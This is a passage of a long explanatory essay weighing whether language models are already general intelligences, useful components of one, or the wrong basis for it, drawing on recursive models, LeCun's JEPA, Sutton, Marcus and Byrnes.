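A model has to know how to use these parts, and that skill can be trained. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. The examples came from tasks unrelated to the tests, yet the small model's scores rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. Training changed its weights, but the Python session, the stored prompt and the repeated calls stayed outside them. The result comes from one small model, trained by the people who proposed the design, but it's the most direct evidence that a model can absorb the skill of using a part while the part stays separate.

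Models could still learn more of the skill in training. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints from the researchers about how to divide up the problems. On mathematics, the recursive model without hints scored 5.6%, compared with 26.0% for the plain model. Sutton expects learning to replace human knowledge of the kind these hints contain.

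*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to recurse. Such a model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. It sees only the current subproblem, while a stack holds the unfinished ones. Even if the model learns well when to open a new context, something outside the network still has to maintain the stack and give the model the right part of it.

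Skills therefore seem to move into the weights more easily than resources do. A model can learn in training how to write a proof or when to run a program, but if training ended last month, its weights can't contain a file that a colleague changed this morning. A network also can't match an ordinary processor's speed and accuracy at long calculations. Lasting memory is harder to classify, because continual learning might one day move much of it into the weights.

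The model's role has changed as well. In FunSearch, a program written by people decided when to call the model and what to show it, whereas in a recursive language model the network writes the program that makes the calls. *Generative AI vs. AGI* would count this as a language model with tools, because the model does most of the orchestrating. A supporter of the scaling view could therefore accept all of Zhang's findings and reply that a disk, a processor and a loop are hardly "new parts", since every computer already had them.

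## Is a language model already a general intelligence?

The component view assumes that nobody has built a general intelligence yet. In the forum argument about "primitive AI", one commenter replied that general intelligence was already here, and several researchers have defended that position in print. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), predicted that people would one day recognise ChatGPT and its rivals as the first true examples of AGI. In February 2026, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached a similar conclusion in a comment in *Nature*.

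The argument has three premises:

- General intelligence means competence at a wide range of tasks. It doesn't require perfection or every ability humans have.
- A system that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tests has general intelligence, whatever process produces its answers.
- Present language models perform that well.

If all three are true, the component view is wrong to claim that a language model alone is not enough.

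### What counts as general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig begin by contrasting language models with narrow AI. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections, and Deep Blue played chess. Each did only the task it was built for. Language models cover nearly any topic and many kinds of task, in dozens of languages, and some handle images and sound. They can also follow instructions for tasks nobody trained them on. Their example is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate".

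The essay compares these models to ENIAC, the computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had very little memory, but it was a general-purpose machine because people could program it with loops and conditions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise treat the models' invented citations and arithmetic mistakes as flaws in something that is already general. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which sells such models.

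Chen and his co-authors add that no individual person knows everything or can solve every problem. Johnson, who wrote about their comment for the University of California, quotes Chen as saying that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. The four also don't require physical skill for general intelligence, since Stephen Hawking's disability didn't make him less intelligent. They don't require a system to set its own goals either, and they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked.

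*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, drew several objections from readers. Daniel Story noticed that the comment begins with a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It later calls requiring a body a bias towards humans, although its own definition takes humans as the standard. This is a problem only if controlling a body is a cognitive task, and many definitions of AGI leave it out. But it would be easy to choose which abilities are inessential by looking at what language models lack.

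Learning from a few examples is harder to leave out of the requirements for general intelligence. Someone who gets an unfamiliar task every week needs to learn quickly, so the speed of learning is part of the ability. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, where the task stays the same.

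### What the models have shown

Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 for their 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They used a 1994 definition of intelligence, which 52 experts had signed, according to *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. They reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields at close to human level. In one demonstration, it proved in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The verse was newer than the proof, which had probably appeared many times in its training data.

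Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quotes the researchers as calling GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI". The Decoder reported that they also wrote that this didn't mean GPT-4 "comes close to being able to do anything that a human can do". GPT-4 was also weak on parts of the 1994 definition, since it planned badly in Kambhampati and colleagues' tests and couldn't store long-term memories.

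By 2026, Chen and his co-authors could cite much better models. They divide the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and Johnson notes that another group at their university found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as an Olympiad gold medal, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the best models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be too much because very few people reach it.

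The Olympiad result is solid, but practical reasoning is weaker. In the *TREK* travel tests, the best model produced a completely correct plan for fewer than half of the solvable requests.

Exam results can also mislead. A person who passes a bar exam can probably handle many related questions that weren't on it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that passing doesn't imply the same ability in a model tuned to the exam. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly says that a machine with a good score on a human test may be unable to do what a human with that score could do.

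### Leatherette and look-up tables

The forum commenter who called language models possible components also objected that *Sparks* only described behaviour. Leatherette may look and feel like leather, but it is a different material under a microscope, so it's wrong to call it leather. A language model might likewise produce intelligent answers without being intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a stricter version in the Daily Nous discussion. He describes a table that lists a sensible reply to every message anyone could type. A machine that only looked up replies in it would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impossible to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of just 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. He uses the example to show that good answers don't by definition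 amount to intelligence.

Chen and his co-authors reply that people also infer each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without ever looking inside each other's heads. Maudlin thinks this leaves out what people already know about each other. When someone answers a hard question, we know that they have a human brain, and we usually know whether they're getting help from a phone. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store at a glance. A shopper who knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit would be right to look more closely.

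Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), give evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs that contained people could do the same with new photographs, but that doesn't show that they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

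Whether this matters depends on whether "intelligence" describes how a system works or what it can do. Leatherette can't be leather because leather is a particular material, whereas a bridge can be stone or steel as long as it carries traffic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat intelligence more like a bridge. They reject the criticism that a system must work in a certain way to count as AGI. They distinguish this from the criticism that a particular method won't produce a system that passes good tests, which could be refuted by using the method to build one that does.

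The process still matters on their account, because tests cover only a small sample of the situations a system might face. An engineer who knew that a bridge was papier-mâché would not trust it just because ten cars had crossed safely. The news experiment suggests that people should be careful about relying on a model when evidence is scarce, even if its ratings have been good so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models that pass many tests of human-like thinking but fail after small changes to the questions, and models whose written answers don't match what they do as agents.

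Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we already know the process by which language models produce their output. Developers designed them to predict tokens, and he thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without attributing understanding or intelligence to them. He says human behaviour has no such alternative explanation.

But knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it reaches an answer. Gurnee and colleagues had to look inside Claude to find the intermediate results of a sum. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews other evidence that models contain circuits for multi-step reasoning. These findings are strong evidence that language models aren't look-up tables, but weaker evidence that they are generally intelligent, since a system can work through a sum in the right order and still fail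 at many other tasks.

### Skills trained one at a time

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, accepts that language models are more general than earlier AI, but thinks their breadth comes partly from laborious work on one domain after another. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he explains that a company may have to find or generate large amounts of data, then clean and rewrite it, before its model does well in a specialised area of finance. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated websites where it can practise.

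Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are already general, but they also say that much of the work in narrow AI consists of preparing data for specific tasks. If developers produce a language model's skills in the same way, the model may be closer to a large collection of narrow systems than its range suggests. People also need separate training for law and medicine, but Ng points out that they can adapt to a wider range of tasks than a model can, with far less text and practice.

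Researchers can look for signs of general intelligence in language models' benchmark scores. Psychologists use the term for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. They measure it by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40–60%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks and found that the combination accounted for 90% of the variation between models.

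The figure fell for newer models. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. This drop would be expected if developers had begun to improve particular skills separately, but four models are far too few to support a conclusion. With four models and four tests, the common factor will always account for at least 33% of the variation, even if the abilities are unrelated. Krakauer himself treats the result as provisional.

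The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone makes scores rise together. A more basic problem is that the correlation describes a group of models, so it can't show whether any particular model is a general intelligence. It would be perfect even if every model were bad at everything, as long as some were consistently less bad.

Unfamiliar tasks test more directly whether a model's breadth extends beyond its training. GPT-6 Astra's results on the new games in ARC-AGI-3 count against a strong version of Ng's argument, which appears to predate them. Astra scored 99.9% in one harness, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. Games are only one kind of new task, and a model could master all of them and still be unable to take over a colleague's half-finished court case.

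### Whole jobs

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that models rely heavily on people to set their tasks, judge the results and correct them. Some of their evidence about work is old, including two studies of which job tasks AI can do. They cite an estimate that AI automation will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that gain depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. OpenAI's more recent figures are better evidence. Its agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they couldn't have done a researcher's whole job without help.

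Chen and his co-authors think commercial standards confuse the issue. According to Johnson, they say industry leaders often judge AI by profitability and ask for perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of an individual person.

Hardly anyone could do a new job unaided. A new accountant needs a manager to explain the company's accounts and colleagues to catch mistakes, but needs much less help after six months. A language model with fixed weights and no stored notes would still need the same explanations as on its first day. Failure at whole jobs therefore counts against a model's generality mainly when the model fails because it doesn't learn on the job, and much less when it fails because the company hasn't given it a password.

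### The same models under different definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes generality, the range of tasks a system can do, from performance, how well it does them compared with people. A chess program can have superhuman performance and almost no generality. In this scheme, an "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most such tasks, and higher levels require at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

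In September 2023, Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, rated ChatGPT and similar systems "Competent" at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, and "Emerging" at most others, including mathematics. They rated the systems "Emerging AGI" overall, the same level at which they placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI. Both groups thus agreed that the models were general, but Morris and colleagues did not think them reliable enough to count as AGI in the usual sense.

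The table shows how much the answer depends on the standard.

| Standard for AGI | How language models compare |
|---|---|
| Competent at almost any information task that people can pose in words and score (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | They had reached it by 2023, according to the essay |
| At least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues, "Emerging") | They had reached it by 2023 |
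| At least as good as the median skilled adult at most such tasks (Morris and colleagues, "Competent") | They had not reached it in 2023, and there is no agreed set of tests to settle it now |
| As broad and strong as a well-educated adult's mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025 |
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy (OpenAI's charter) | OpenAI's own task figures suggest that they fall short |
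| Every human cognitive capability (Hassabis) | "Nowhere near", in Hassabis's words |

The "Competent" level is stricter than it sounds because, for each task, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Most people can't program, write contracts or read X-rays, so they would fall below the median programmer, lawyer and radiologist. Hardly any individual would qualify as a Competent AGI, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues' complaint that people ask more of machines than of each other. But Morris and colleagues also require the ability to learn new skills, which people would easily meet.

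Their scheme can't yet settle borderline cases because, as Scientific American notes, it doesn't specify which tasks to test, how many make a system general, or how to compare the system with humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that companies that sell models also supply many of the definitions. It cites Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, as suggesting that some models have reached a kind of AGI, partly because Claude can code about as well as the company's top engineers.

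The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. For instance, young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If she is right, neither the already-general view nor the component view makes sense as stated, since both depend on general intelligence existing.

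Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, would drop the term "AGI" but keep the questions. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term gave a useful direction, just as one can point at a distant cloud without knowing where its edges are. Now the best systems are inside the cloud, satisfying some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so two people can use the term to mean quite different things. She thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022.

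Toner suggests naming the milestone one has in mind, such as AI that can do all of AI research by itself, AI that is as adaptable as humans, or AI that could survive without people to supply its chips and energy. Doing so would improve the argument about components. A language model alone can't maintain a power station. Researchers can test whether it is as adaptable as a person, and its inability to learn lasting skills from experience is good evidence that it isn't.

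### Can a general intelligence also be a part?

An engineer at an aircraft company is a general intelligence and also part of the company. A language model could likewise be generally intelligent and still be a component of something more capable. So the view that language models are already general intelligences conflicts with the claim that a language model alone is not enough for general intelligence, but not with the claim that it is a useful part. Each of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project could have been generally intelligent by a modest definition, even though none produced the proof alone.

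A language model without its harness can do more than an engine removed from a vehicle, but less than an employee who has left a company. An engineer who resigns can still cook dinner and find another job, while an engine on a workshop floor can't transport anyone. The model can still write an essay or solve an Olympiad problem, but it can't open a file or remember the conversation next week.

Smart and Clowes, in *Building AGI One Word at a Time* (2026), question whether a model should be judged without its harness. They draw on the philosophical theory of the extended mind, which holds that notebooks, diagrams and computers can be literal parts of a person's thinking. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a system could be general because it is very good at one thing, building and using "extended mechanisms" that reach beyond its own network.

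Smart and Clowes give three examples. A model can write out its reasoning and use each step as input for the next. It can call a search engine, or a program that interprets images, when it lacks the knowledge or ability. It can also write new tools. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they process tokens instead of letters, but a model can write a three-line program that counts correctly. Smart and Clowes think it would then be wrong to say that the model can't count letters. They also expect larger models to become better at using outside resources, so they don't see scaling and tool use as competing approaches.

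This account needs a limit, since otherwise a system would have every ability of whatever someone connected to it, and a receptionist who can phone a surgeon would count as able to operate. Their emphasis on building supplies part of the limit. The model wrote the letter-counting program but not the interpreter that runs it. Astra also wrote its own notes in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, whereas OpenAI's engineers built the mechanism that preserved its reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness. On this account, the Standard score of 62.7% may be the better measure of how well Astra can extend itself, although Astra also produced the reasoning that the adapter preserved.

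Lasting memory is the hardest case. A model with access to a disk can keep a diary and read it in later conversations. Under the theory, the diary could count as part of the system, as it might for a forgetful person. But a diary is a poor place to store skills. To gain a skill from practice, a model would probably have to arrange further training of its own weights, a much larger extension than writing a three-line program.

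## Is a language model the wrong thing to build on?

Giving a language model a diary, or a way to retrain itself, makes sense only if language models are a good starting point. Supporters of the replacement view think they aren't, and some have raised a lot of money to prove it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), has raised a similar sum for his own company. Both men need investors to believe that language models have limits, just as Altman needs them to believe the opposite.

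The critics mostly argue that a different method will produce general intelligence. Few of them make the much stronger claim that language models will contribute nothing to it.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares the data a child sees with the text used to train a language model. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, so the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. In a February 2026 speech covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he put all the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes too. By these estimates, a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest language models are trained on, and LeCun concludes that training only on text can't produce human-level intelligence.

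The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone can learn. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for three seconds takes in 6 megabytes, which is more than the complete works of Shakespeare. LeCun answers that repetition helps, because a system can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the two are related. That is a good reason to think video is useful for training, but it doesn't show that a byte of video teaches as much as a byte of text.

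Other ways of counting give very different results. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. This total probably leaves out much of what a child's brain learns from vision without the child acting on it. But children born blind also develop general intelligence, so it can't depend on receiving 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes.

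LeCun's former team at Meta has also shown that a large amount of video isn't enough. The team trained V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind he recommends, on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but the model understands far less about the world than the child does. A child chooses where to look and finds out what happens when a cup falls off the table, which may matter more than the number of bytes the child takes in.

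The argument is also dated, because developers now train many language models on images and video as well as text. LeCun further objects that those models learn from video in the wrong way.

### Predicting a scene without drawing it

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. Nobody can do this for the next frame of a video, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. A model that has to predict every pixel of a real scene will also use much of its capacity on unpredictable details that don't matter, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun said in New Delhi that generative methods work for language because it is discrete, and fail for continuous, noisy data.

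His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the software hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder does the same for the hidden part. A second network, the predictor, estimates the second list from the first. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to the second list. The system never has to draw the missing picture, so the encoder can omit the leaves and still record that a ball is rolling towards the sofa.

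If the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs goes into preventing it. A language model can't collapse this way because the text fixes the correct next token.

JEPA is only the part of the design that makes predictions. LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes six modules. The table applies them to a robot fetching a cup from a kitchen table.

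| Module | What it does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors | Locates the cup, the kettle and the robot's own arm |
| World model | Predicts how that state will change, including after an action | Predicts that moving the arm left will knock over the kettle |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is, using some fixed drives and a part that learns to foresee trouble | Gives a high cost to spilling hot water |
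| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and looks for the cheapest | Tries reaching around the kettle |
| Short-term memory | Keeps track of past, present and predicted states and their costs | Keeps the cup's position when the arm blocks the camera |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes perception concentrate on the table and ignore the window |

The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it. The actor revises the sequence until the score stops improving. The robot then carries out the first step and plans again. Once the robot has practised a task enough, it can train a faster network to do the task without this planning.

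None of the six modules is a language model, but the loop resembles Gao's 2020 proposal, in which a planner used GPT-3 to predict what would happen next. The two designs differ mainly in what makes the predictions. In both, searching for the best plan can magnify the predictor's mistakes.

### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The researchers trained the system on internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms and their movements, so that it could learn what actions do. They then used it to control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the picture. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time.

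That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is much easier than fetching a cup from an unfamiliar kitchen. The system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and the researchers had to give it pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one for tasks that involved picking things up and putting them down. LeCun's design is supposed to break a big goal into smaller ones by itself.

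LeCun's claim that predicting numbers beats predicting pixels has better evidence. He and his colleagues showed an earlier version of V-JEPA pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They measured how far each video departed from the model's predictions. On one standard set of these tests, the impossible video produced the larger error 98% of the time. A model that predicted pixels and language models that accept video scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. But on a harder set that Meta published a few months later, its own models did little better than guessing, while people got nearly everything right.

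The claim that generative methods fail for video now looks too strong. Google's Genie 3 works by producing pixels, and it generates realistic scenes that a user can walk around in. But according to Transformer, these scenes last only a few minutes and allow few actions. World Labs, which makes a similar system, admits that such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". The head of Odyssey, another company in the field, compares current world models to GPT-2. If he is right, nobody yet knows which kind of world model will improve most with more data and computing power.

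LeCun told the New Delhi audience that language models are strong where language supports reasoning, as in code, mathematics and law. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he called them useful but not a route to real intelligence. The V-JEPA 2 team even connected its video encoder to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions about what was happening in a video. The language model produced the answers and a different kind of network processed the video, which is close to what the component view predicts.

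### Do language models have world models?

In the same speech, LeCun said that agents must predict the consequences of their actions and that language models cannot do this. Researchers have tested a version of this claim by training small networks on a world with exactly known rules.

The first well-known experiment used Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 grid. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves about 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained a second network to read the position of the discs from the model's internal numbers, and it was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. When they changed those numbers to match a slightly different board, the model suggested moves that were legal on the changed board, which showed that it had an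 internal board and used it to choose moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with taxi journeys in New York. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions until they could give a legal next turn nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by those turns, it was full of streets that don't exist, some passing over others. The errors mattered when the route changed unexpectedly. With random detours at 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

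That network was trained on the shortest routes. Another network with the same design, trained on random routes, had a better map and handled detours much better. The first network's bad map was therefore due at least partly to its training examples. The shortest routes use the same few roads, so a network trained only on them doesn't learn the others.

In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The forces the network predicted did not follow this law. The formula that fitted them best was nonsense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

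The result means that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the underlying cause. The network may still have learned something about planets, since Kepler also predicted orbits well without Newton's law. The weakness of this evidence is equally a problem for LeCun, because a JEPA also learns by predicting and could get good at predicting falling cups without learning anything like gravity.

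All these networks were tiny by current standards, and each was trained on only one kind of data. A large language model is trained on Newton's work and thousands of explanations of how to apply it. The small networks show what training on sequences can and can't produce by itself, but not what a frontier model contains. Vafa's groups also tested some larger models. GPT-4 could solve puzzles about who sits where, yet it didn't reliably treat two descriptions of the same seating plan as equivalent. In the orbit study, several reasoning models, including o3, failed to recover Newton's law from examples of forces, though those models are now more than a year old.

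More recent evidence, from GPT-6 Astra's games, counts against LeCun's "cannot". Astra wrote a program to predict the guards' movements in a maze, and that program is a world model in LeCun's sense, although it is outside the model's weights and the maze was much simpler and tidier than a kitchen. LeCun's stronger point is that no robot can do what a cat can do, but this is as true of robots controlled by V-JEPA 2 as of those controlled by language models.

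### Learning from people or from consequences

Rich Sutton objects to the training objective rather than the data. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a language model learns to say what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen and acts to get what it wants. He doesn't count next-word prediction as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. If a user reacts unexpectedly, the model doesn't learn to expect that reaction next time.

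This describes pre-training accurately but fits later training much less well. When developers train a model by rewarding correct solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, the model learns from the consequences of what it did. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It adds that most of what the models know still comes from human text, and that they struggle in open-ended situations where it's hard to say which action deserves a reward.

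Silver would leave out the human text altogether. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. He hopes a more general system could learn other subjects the same way, and go beyond what people know because it never copied them.

AlphaZero had advantages that few subjects offer. The rules of chess gave it a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of every game, and it played about 44 million games. A robot that took one minute for each attempt would need 84 years to make as many. Self-driving cars show how much experience such systems can need in the real world. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and they still make strange mistakes. A learner in Florida needs only 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence,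 but has also had about 16 years to find out how objects and other people behave.

Human text provides something similar for a language model. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An untrained network choosing tokens at random would produce that answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so there would never be a success to reward. R1-Zero could learn from rewards because it could already solve some competition problems when reinforcement learning began. Imitation and reinforcement therefore work well together, at least for tasks that people have written a lot about.

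Sutton could accept this and still say that models would do better without the imitation. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, started by copying human players, and the version that didn't copy them played better. But current training still doesn't answer the part of his criticism about users, because a model normally stops learning after its release, however it learned before.

### What Gary Marcus would keep

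Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, calls language models "a dress rehearsal" for AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* makes clear that he means language models give people a chance to think about what the world would be like with AGI. His remark is about preparing society and doesn't imply that language models will be part of the eventual system.

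His complaint about the models is that nobody can reliably control them. A developer can tell a model not to make things up, and it will still make things up. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a comparable failure by Claude Opus 4.7 in a Pokémon game. The model correctly worked out why it couldn't use an item, predicted that another attempt would fail, and then made several more attempts. This is one person's anecdote, but it counts against the view that language models lack only a world model, because the model predicted the result correctly and still didn't change what it did.

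Marcus has argued for decades that AI should combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can look up and reason with. He would keep the networks' ability to learn patterns from large amounts of data and add a store of knowledge, a reasoning program and a model of the situation that the system keeps up to date. In 2025 he claimed that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run ordinary code. If a language model with a Python interpreter counts as the kind of hybrid he wants, Marcus is closer to the component view than to the replacement view.

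The same is true of Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Unreasonable Labs. Cao told Transformer that a language model is like a net, which has holes however densely one weaves it. He wants to combine the model with a changing graph of concepts, so that it can form ideas its training didn't contain. His company says its system proposed a structure like a butterfly's wing when an engineer wanted a strong, light, flexible sheet. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got something similar, though they admit they weren't qualified to judge the results. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the example is poor evidence that the graph of concepts added anything.

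### Could a model learn linear algebra from a textbook?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) and the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives a more precise argument for why language models will fall short. When people learn a difficult subject, the connections in their brains change over weeks or months. A language model can imitate what learners write, but once its weights are fixed, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary activity.

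Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which someone trains a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. The concepts in linear algebra depend on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A language model's layers run once, in order, for each token, so they can build only so many new concepts on top of each other before the model has to produce an output. For the next token, they start again with the same weights, which the textbooks have not changed.

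His critics answered that the model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. It could write an explanation of matrices in terms it already handles well, read that explanation back, and use it to work on the next concept. Developers could train it to write such notes well. Byrnes replied that the notes would only be more textbook pages to learn, because a student who sent her finished notes back in time to herself would still have to spend weeks studying them.

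Nobody has run the experiment, and the existing evidence is ambiguous. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of Claude's workspace, written steps partly replaced it, which suggests that notes can make up for limited room inside the network. But those steps use numbers and operations that Claude had already learned, and Byrnes is asking about concepts that it hasn't. ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test, since Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but those rules involved familiar things like walls and guards. Byrnes seems right that notes are a poor substitute for learning a whole new subject, but his critics' argument doesn't depend on an AI learning one that way. One of them pointed out that an AI could automate much of AI research with the mathematics it already has.

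It is harder to say when a language model has been changed and when it has been replaced. A commenter mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the language model. Byrnes doesn't think this is real continual learning. He also said that if ordinary code collected new data and kept retraining a model, and this worked, the learning would come from the code and not from imitation. He may be right about that, but the language model would still be a component of the system.

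Byrnes, by contrast, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains to be discovered, and that the human brain proves it exists. He thinks an AI based on it might need only one gaming graphics card, even for training. One reader objected that the brain's cortex seems to do roughly what a language model does, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. The missing part might then be the equivalent of the brain's other regions, and AGI would look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Another reader suggested in *Foom & Doom 1* that developers could combine a new method with language models instead of choosing between them.

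### How long would a new method take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common argument that AGI is far away because it needs a new method. He asks how new the method would have to be. LeCun thinks that AGI may come from deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), but not from language models. Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. On Alexander's dates, LeCun would therefore go back to before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Marcus would go back to before about 2010.

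Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that nothing as important replaces it is 50% over the next nine years and 9/12, or 75%, over the next three. That leaves a 25% chance that something does replace it within three years. For a change as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within a little over five years.

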